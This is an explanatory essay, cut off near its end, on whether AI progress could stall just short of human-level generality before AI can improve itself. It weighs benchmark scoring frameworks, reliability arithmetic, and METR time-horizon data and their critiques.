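# Could AI progress stall near human level before AI can improve itself?

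## The argument that progress could stall just short of full generality

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can now do much of the cognitive work that people do, from writing software to answering graduate-level science questions. The companies that build them also want AI to take over the work of building better AI. One view is that progress will stall before that happens, because the last 5 to 10 percent of general capability, including the judgement needed for frontier science, will be much harder to reach than everything before it. In a stall, the best systems would gain little general capability for years, even if they became cheaper and more widely used. Offices, hospitals and laboratories would use AI constantly, but improving it would still depend on human researchers.

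General capability here means how much of the range of human cognitive work a system can do, and how well. "Human level" is a looser phrase, because people differ so much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that would outperform large groups of experts on virtually every task. Its rough gauge for such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Progress could stall in the wide gap between these two levels. The median person cannot do frontier science, so a system could count as AGI in this sense and still lack a leading researcher's abilities. Such a system is nearly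 general, meaning that it does most cognitive work at least as well as typical people, but it lacks some abilities or people cannot rely on it in some tasks.

### How developers make and run present models

A present-day model is a neural network, made of many layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection's strength is a number called a "weight", and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text written by people. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a model with very broad knowledge.

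Developers then refine the model, mainly by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Sometimes people judge the attempts. In mathematics and code, a program can judge them by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. This training suits verifiable tasks, whose results anyone can check easily and reliably. It suits open-ended tasks much less, because the worker must partly judge the goal, the method and the standard of success. This difference matters more than it used to because, as Genewein and colleagues note, these later stages have started to use as much computing power as pre-training, and even more.

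After training, ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. Users can give the model documents, and software can keep notes for it. A new employee who writes a bad report in the first week usually writes a better one by the tenth, but a person or program has to give the model the same lesson again. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gained in use, is still a research goal.

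What a frozen model can do still depends on how people run it. Given more computation, it can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which has brought large gains in mathematics, software and science. Surrounding software, called "scaffolding", gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer. A model with scaffolding is called an "agent", and it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

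### Self-improvement, from I. J. Good onwards

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to the passage as Vernor Vinge later quoted it in *Technological Singularity*.

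This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better still. The loop is self-amplifying when each gain causes a further gain at least as large. If each further gain is smaller, the effect dies away. For example, if every gain caused another half its size, all the gains together would add up to only twice the first one.

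Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it doesn't settle what happens if a machine can do only 95% of human work. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), comes closer to that case. In it, Good supposed that the hard part would be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby's would cost many times more, but going from there to the baby Newton's would take only a "further small percentage increase in cost". Good also allowed for a "ceiling" that would leave machines "merely fantastically useful". They would translate, write music and poetry at great speed, and transform research and trade, but most of their output would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought the ceiling was the less likely outcome. He guessed that the whole development would arrive in 1978, so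 his sense of the costs deserves little weight, but the two possibilities he described are still in dispute.

### The four premises

The modern case for a ceiling, or at least a long delay, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. It is possible to measure general capability as a share of the human range, and AI is close to covering that range.
2. The remaining share is much harder to reach than what came before, and may be out of reach for present designs.
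3. Automating AI research requires that share.
4. Without it, AI's help to AI research is too weak to carry progress across the gap.

Conclusion: nearly general systems spread widely, for years, without driving their own improvement.

A figure such as 95 percent depends on which tasks are counted and how each is weighted, so premise 1 assumes more than it appears to. The share that remains also doesn't determine how hard it will be to finish. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), for example, reported in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI was only about halfway to AGI by one framework, but they expected mostly business-as-usual research and engineering to cover the rest.

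Premise 2 has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the remaining progress requires new ideas and a long time. The 2025 forum essay *A Bear Case* takes this view, predicting continued progress but arguing that none of the known ways of advancing AI would suffice for AGI. Even Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind see a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs additions, such as continual learning, before it reaches human level.

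The stronger form of the argument is that the basic design of current models has a limit that more data, computing power or surrounding software cannot remove. One candidate in the DeepMind report is an "abstraction barrier". Models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The report gives the example of a model trained on a vast body of text containing only science from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity, but this is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment at scale, and the report treats the barrier as an open question. Overall, the report considers a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because developers can copy digital minds, speed them up and have them share what they learn.

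The ability at issue in premise 3 is often research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, observed that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Salvaggio (2026) raised the same doubt in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Models improve quickly at coding because it is verifiable, but it does not follow that they will improve at the other things self-improvement would need.

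Premise 4 is about quantity, and much of the disagreement is over it. Someone can grant that AI lacks taste and still expect a great acceleration if AI does everything else in research a hundred times faster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) doubts that the speedup would be so large. He argued in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that even unlimited instant code would not necessarily double the speed of research, because researchers would still wait for scarce chips to run their experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept that experiments set a limit but find it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of artificial research assistants would make a negligible difference.

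The argument has two weaknesses in how its premises fit together. First, the closer AI is to covering the human range, the more of the research process it can presumably do, so a strong version of premise 1 makes premise 4 harder to defend. A defender has to claim that the rest of research depends on the small share AI can't do. Second, even if all four premises are true, human researchers might still find the missing ingredient in two years, using AI as an ordinary tool. A lasting stall requires that people also fail to close the gap, despite the very large sums now going into chips and research, and nothing in premises 3 and 4 shows that they would fail.

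The claim about wide use is stronger because it doesn't depend on further gains in capability. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### A fast boat on a wide ocean

Steve Newman set out much of this argument early on, in *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 post on the blog Second Thoughts. At the time, critics were complaining that AI had barely advanced since GPT-4 in March 2023, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AGI might arrive by 2026 or 2027. Newman argued that progress was fast but AGI was still far away.

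His main reason was that people test AI on tasks that are easy to test. He pictured a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every other event too, but it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate. His examples of work that nobody could yet hand to an AI included troubleshooting an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel. He thought self-improvement was "several breakthroughs away". AI would need creativity, insight and broad coherent competence to lead its own development, and each step towards those seemed to require a new technique that people had to invent, such as the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

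Newman accepted premises 2 to 4 but not premise 1, because he thought the untested part of human work was large. He called his evidence only suggestive, which seems right. A reader commented under the essay that several of the examples showed a lack of access, and that an AI given the team's email and chat history might troubleshoot quite well. Newman's expectations have since changed. In May 2026, he wrote in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that AI seemed to be starting to accelerate its own development that year, and that he expected capability to keep advancing indefinitely.

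### What people mean by a plateau

Much of the public argument about a "plateau" confuses a stall, in which the best systems stop improving much, with a slowdown, in which they keep improving at a lower rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes separate scenarios for the two in 2030, developed with the OECD. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, and a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics, which continued more slowly after its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. A slowdown would delay AI in crossing the gap, but it would not produce the long standstill that the four premises are meant to support.

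Slow adoption is not a sign of a stall, because the best systems may be improving quickly while hospitals and small firms take years to use them. Medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Strong sales are not evidence against a stall either, since nearly general systems would sell very well if the argument is right.

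A disappointing product is weaker evidence than any of these. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether AI would stop improving much for a while. Wiblin says that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, and that within months a new generation of coding agents changed many programmers' minds.

### AI in December 2026

The best systems have kept improving since then. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that include a solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. According to Wiblin, by July the leading models often completed software tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours, and had exceeded the top of the scale that the evaluation group METR uses to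 measure this. METR has since estimated that AI assistance is speeding up progress at Anthropic, though Salvaggio objects that the estimate relies on benchmarks. Results on messier work are more mixed. An AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and completed the Swedish paperwork, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin calls this a partial success, and adds that no existing test can show whether the gap between AI performance on clean and messy tasks is closing or widening.

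## What "the last 5 to 10 percent" of general capability could measure

Premise 1 gives a percentage for how much of the human range AI covers, and the missing percentage could measure three different things. Models may lack an ability, as present-day models lack continual learning. They may fail a task on every attempt. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026) gives the example of organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which AI still did worse than almost everyone at the time. Or they may solve a task on some attempts and fail on others.

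Test results rarely show whether a model always fails on certain tasks or occasionally fails on any task. Suppose a model tries 1,000 tasks once each and gets 900 right. It may have no chance on the other 100, or it may have a 90% chance on every task. Running it again and keeping whatever passes a check would help greatly in the second case but not in the first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the failure rate of AI agents at roughly one attempt in three, which is consistent with either case.

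The number also depends on whose abilities count as 100%. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions of AGI in current use. One requires AI to perform most human professions at the level of a typical person, another requires it to perform virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of the best professionals, and OpenAI's requires it to do most economically valuable work. Measuring the 95% against typical people and the missing 5%, such as frontier science, against experts mixes two scales.

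Even for one model, the figure varies widely between tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% at operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% at automating workflows with many steps. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out, it scored 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% with the standard software, which discarded that reasoning.

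OpenAI's president suggested at the launch that people might later see Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, disagreed that a full score would prove this, because closed puzzle worlds lack the open-ended complexity of the real one. The consultancy Forrester classed the model as an early form of AGI, while the AGI Society found the evidence insufficient. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* notes that part of the difference comes from abilities for which the society found no comparable test. The model may or may not have these abilities.

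### A score out of 100

Khoja and Hiscott's "halfway" estimate uses the framework in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which gives the percentage a definite meaning. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrower ones. The framework leaves out physical abilities and gives 10 points to each of ten cognitive ones.

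| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unstated rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds or images in mind | 2 | 4 | 6 |
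| Long-term memory storage | Recalling last week's conversation | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally, spotting an impossible event in a video | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Reading fast, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 | 7 |
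| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The framework is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, and two graders may disagree.

Only 4 of GPT-5's 43 missing points were in knowledge and reasoning. Another 11 were in speed and hearing, which include tasks such as drawing circles with a mouse and repeating a rhythm. An AI researcher needs little of either ability. The framework leaves out research taste because it covers what well-educated people can commonly do, not specialist know-how. A system could therefore score 100% and be no use at frontier science. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI", which would do all AI research and development without people, as a separate milestone that might come before or after AGI.

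The score is also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues list results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original table. GPT-5 is 16 months old and now ranks 71st of 242 models on the research group Epoch AI's measure, so its score of 57% is weak evidence of how close the best systems are to 100%.

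### Ordinary engineering, with one exception

Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott asked what kind of advance each missing point would take. They distinguished business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pre-trained transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Most of their evidence is how fast scores were already rising. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. The human average was 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Other gaps seemed to come from neglect. A small company, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest laboratories, so those laboratories had probably given hearing a low priority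 rather than found it hard to improve. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so much less often.

They also argued that some apparent reasoning failures were actually errors in visual perception. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text. Later results fit this optimism about visual puzzles. GPT-5 scored 10% on the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the best score is now 96%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page.

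Intuitive physics was a harder case because models did barely better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible, and researchers such as Yann LeCun thought fixing this would take a more fundamental advance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to bring large gains, mainly because general progress tends to raise many scores at once.

Their one clear exception was long-term memory storage, or continual learning, which they thought needed a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. If ordinary engineering closes every other gap, the score reaches 90% and stops there until someone solves memory, so their optimistic account, like the argument for a stall, leaves the hardest problem for the last 10 percent. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.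 Such a score requires more than half of the memory points, so the forecast partly depends on the breakthrough. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory, so no trend supports that part of the forecast.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many reasonable choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that someone still has to choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results, and that these choices could change the verdict. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides human cognition into a different set of abilities, which would produce a different percentage.

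The rule for combining ability scores into one number matters most near the top of the scale. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine equally weighted abilities and zero on a tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. For a system that scores 90% on every ability, both means are 90%. An arithmetic mean of 90% could therefore describe a system that is slightly weak at everything, or one that excels in every other ability but has total amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues give the system with amnesia as a warning about their own score, and recommend publishing the whole profile of ability scores with it.

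*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a family of scores to address this worry. The formula raises each ability's score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* decreases, strengths make up less for weaknesses, until only the weakest ability counts. GPT-5's overall score starts at 58%, one percentage point above the current figure, and falls to 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% at 0 and 0% at −1. Averaged over the range from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

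Those lower figures need some caution. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, without which GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0%, not 16%. The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. In the example with nine perfect abilities, raising the tenth from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 63%, even though the system's memory is still only 1% of human level. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but later models have nearly solved that test, so the match is weak evidence.

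The right rule depends on how far strengths can replace missing abilities. Programmers load a whole codebase into a model's working memory because it has no lasting memory of the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it breaks down when a job builds up days or weeks of context. On existing tests, though, substitution seems to work fairly well. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fitted a statistical model in which strong skills offset weak ones, and this model predicted test scores better than a version that allowed only partial offsetting. Most of those tests are much shorter than a research project, so the result doesn't show whether a system without lasting memory could run one.

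### Why scores flatten near the top

Even on a single agreed test, a model that improves steadily gains fewer points each year as its score nears 100%. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, so its odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1, and those odds double every year. Its score rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3.

A log-odds scale removes this effect. It uses the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90% becomes ln 9, or 2.20, and 95% becomes ln 19, or 2.94. The difference is about 0.75, roughly the same as the step from 50% to 68%. A 5-point gain near the top can therefore represent as much progress as an 18-point gain in the middle, and a curve that flattens near 100% isn't evidence that the underlying ability has stopped growing.

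The log-odds scale also partly supports the argument for a stall. On this scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so "finishing" the last 5 percent only makes sense with a target below 100%. If the odds double every year, a model at 95% needs about 2.4 years to reach 99% and 5.7 years to reach 99.9%. AI could therefore take a long time to become reliable enough for work that demands very high reliability, even without a slowdown. The scale is also just a way of drawing the chart, so it doesn't guarantee that each doubling takes the same effort. Premise 2 could still be true if the later doublings take far more.

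Faulty questions create a false ceiling. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of a test, a perfect system will score about 95%. A system that makes mistakes on 1% of the sound questions will score about 94.1%, and one that makes mistakes on 0.1% will score about 94.9%. The second system makes a tenth as many real errors but scores less than a point higher. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* suggests estimating a ceiling for each nearly saturated test, so that its last few points don't count as extremely difficult. The index already includes a floor for guessing, which is 25% on an exam with four options per question.

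A model that seems close to a perfect score on a test can fall far short of one under a stricter marking rule. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) marked the same 615 questions in two ways. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% under the standard rule and 47.6% under a stricter one called "Complete Answer" scoring, so its shortfall was about 13 or 52 percentage points depending on the rule.

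### Scales with no maximum

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by joining many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

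Equivalently, the log-odds of success equal *α*(*C* − *D*). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and each further point of capability adds *α*, the slope, to the log-odds. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well and saturates quickly.

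Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a table of test results. No model has taken every test, but enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests that Epoch can compare the difficulty of a hard new benchmark with that of an easy old one. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is.

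Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. GPT-5 scored 91% on a competition-style mathematics test, which left later models at most 9 points to gain, and the best of them has scored 100%. Meanwhile, the highest score on the index has reached 173.

Genewein and colleagues consider this way of joining benchmarks a sound basis for extrapolating capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and uses one for simplicity. Developers can also raise their models' scores by training for particular benchmarks. The index covers only work that someone has turned into a scored test, so it could keep rising while models barely improved at open-ended work. It also cannot measure a last 5 percent,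 because its scale has no maximum and no mark for human level.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add a line for human level and found that one wasn't enough, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. Its version has four scales and several levels of human skill. At the end of August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models were above every human level, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about as good as a skilled generalist on long practical tasks, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

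These placings are rough because the lab had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and four of its ten runs placed the human levels differently. Much of the lead in science also comes from recall. On one of the chemistry tests, chemists with doctorates scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. Still, no single percentage could describe a system that is ahead of all experts on one scale and behind them on another.

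### The kind of gap each premise needs

Premise 1 holds up if it is read loosely, as the claim that AI does most cognitive work about as well as typical people. The later premises depend much more on which abilities AI still lacks than on how much it lacks.

The strong form of premise 2, that the architecture itself sets a limit, requires the last 5 to 10 percent to be an ability that models lack. A task can stay unsolved because nobody has trained a model on it or given it the right tools, and unreliable success is a matter of degree, so neither is evidence of a limit in the basic design. The weaker form, that the remaining progress is slow, is compatible with a missing ability, unsolved tasks or unreliable success. It may fit unreliable success best, because each further cut in the failure rate could take as long as the one before.

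Premise 3 requires unsolved tasks within AI research itself. A system that scores 80% might automate that research if its weaknesses are poor hearing and slow reactions, while one that scores 100% might fail to if it has no research taste. Premise 4 depends on how much human time the failures take up. A failed attempt uses only computing power if a program can check the result, but if a researcher has to read every result to find the bad ones, a modest failure rate could cancel much of the speedup.

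The conclusion also assumes that these systems are in use nearly everywhere. That is unlikely for an AI that fails one time in ten at everything, since hospitals and banks would hold back. It is more plausible for an AI that lacks an ability that research needs and most other jobs don't. Lasting memory is a poor candidate, because ordinary employees rely on it every day. Research taste is a better one, but neither the ten-part score nor Epoch AI's index measures it.

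## Why the last failures may be the slowest to remove

Unreliability alone could make Premise 2 true, even if AI lacks no particular ability. Driverless cars are the usual comparison. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that a computer steered for about 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, which later became the company Waymo. In 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Large numbers of rides came later. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

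Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software for five years, said in 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Each added nine, as in going from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If a demonstration works 90% of the time and the product has to work 99.999% of the time, the demonstration is only a fifth of the work, although it looks like nearly all of it. On this account, the last stretch is long because a safe car needs so many nines. Human drivers set a high standard, with a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

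One technology's history is weak evidence about another's. Driverless cars also never strictly stalled, since they kept improving during the years when few people could ride in one.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks require high reliability even when no single mistake is dangerous. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one bad step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. It can also handle tasks ten times as long, since its chance of success falls to one half after 693 steps rather than 69.

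This arithmetic assumes that nobody repairs a bad step. If an agent errs on one step in 100 but notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, it does about as well as an agent that errs on one step in 1,000. Errors can also cause further errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early mistakes made models that answered without reasoning first more likely to err on later steps, but the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed fairly stable through the hundredth turn.

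### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

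The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), which gives the figures below.

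| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% figure is 16 hours | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 5 hours 9 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2 hours 26 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1.4 minutes | about 6 years |

Ord estimated these delays by assuming that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, each extra nine of reliability takes about two more years, which is consistent with Karpathy's remark that every nine takes the same amount of work. Faster doubling would shorten the delays in proportion.

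In this model, years pass between the first AI that can sometimes do a job and the first that can be trusted to do it unsupervised. This gap resembles the long period of nearly general systems that the argument predicts, but progress continues throughout. Every horizon lengthens at the same rate, and the more demanding ones reach a given length later. Progress would stall only if the failure rate stopped falling.

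If the model is right, agents probably work through a long task as a chain of subtasks and recover poorly when one fails. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also points out that the group varied in ability, and its stronger members would keep the average up on long tasks even if each person had a constant failure rate.

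### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. That is 9% of the 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts 32%, or 93 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

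The shortfall matters more at higher success rates. Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a METR-style curve through the 50% and 80% figures gives about 7 seconds. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond the data, but the difference between them shows how much any forecast of highly reliable AI depends on the shape of the curve.

The 80% figure is itself uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent. An agent that gets better at very long tasks flattens the curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones. The margin of error on the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR's later analysis also changed the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.25 in the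 figures Ord used (15 and 59 minutes) to 0.36 in March 2026 (about 20 and 55 minutes). METR warns in another note (2026) that the results are becoming more sensitive to such choices of analysis because agents are solving more of the suite.

Even if the gap is real, it has more than one explanation. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord changed his mind in February 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this. The failure rate could instead be constant within every task, with some tasks much harder than others of the same length. The hard tasks would cause failures even when they are short, which would lower the 80% horizon, while the easy ones would keep the success rate up on long tasks. Such a mix can produce any ratio below a quarter on METR's type of curve.

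Repeated runs support the idea that tasks differ greatly. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own tests showed no sign that failure rates fall during a task. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the tests suggested that failure rates rise, although this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

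A 50% success rate therefore mostly means that the agent reliably succeeds at some tasks and reliably fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each. To raise the rate, developers have to find the kinds of task the agent fails at and train it on them. Engineers working on driverless cars faced a similar problem, having to deal with one unusual road situation after another. The process could be slow because there are many kinds of task to work through, but nothing about it implies that the agent can't learn all of them.

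METR's newest estimates, from May 2026, are for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. The best available figure for the model's 80% horizon, over three hours, comes from a news aggregator, in Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If that is right, the 80% horizon grew more than sixfold in about five months, while the 50% horizon grew perhaps threefold. Reliability was then catching up, whereas we would expect it to lag if the last few percent of failures were the slowest to remove.

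Nobody has comparable evidence for reliability levels of 90%, 99% and higher. METR already regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, because those two have been so similar. This is a reasonable guess, but it is untested at the reliability levels that the argument for a stall is mainly about.

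The horizons also come from a narrow set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer by sight. It reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly.

### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

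High reliability is easier to measure on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants. They kept a family's first question only if it was easy to explain and solve, a wrong answer would look absurd, and at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

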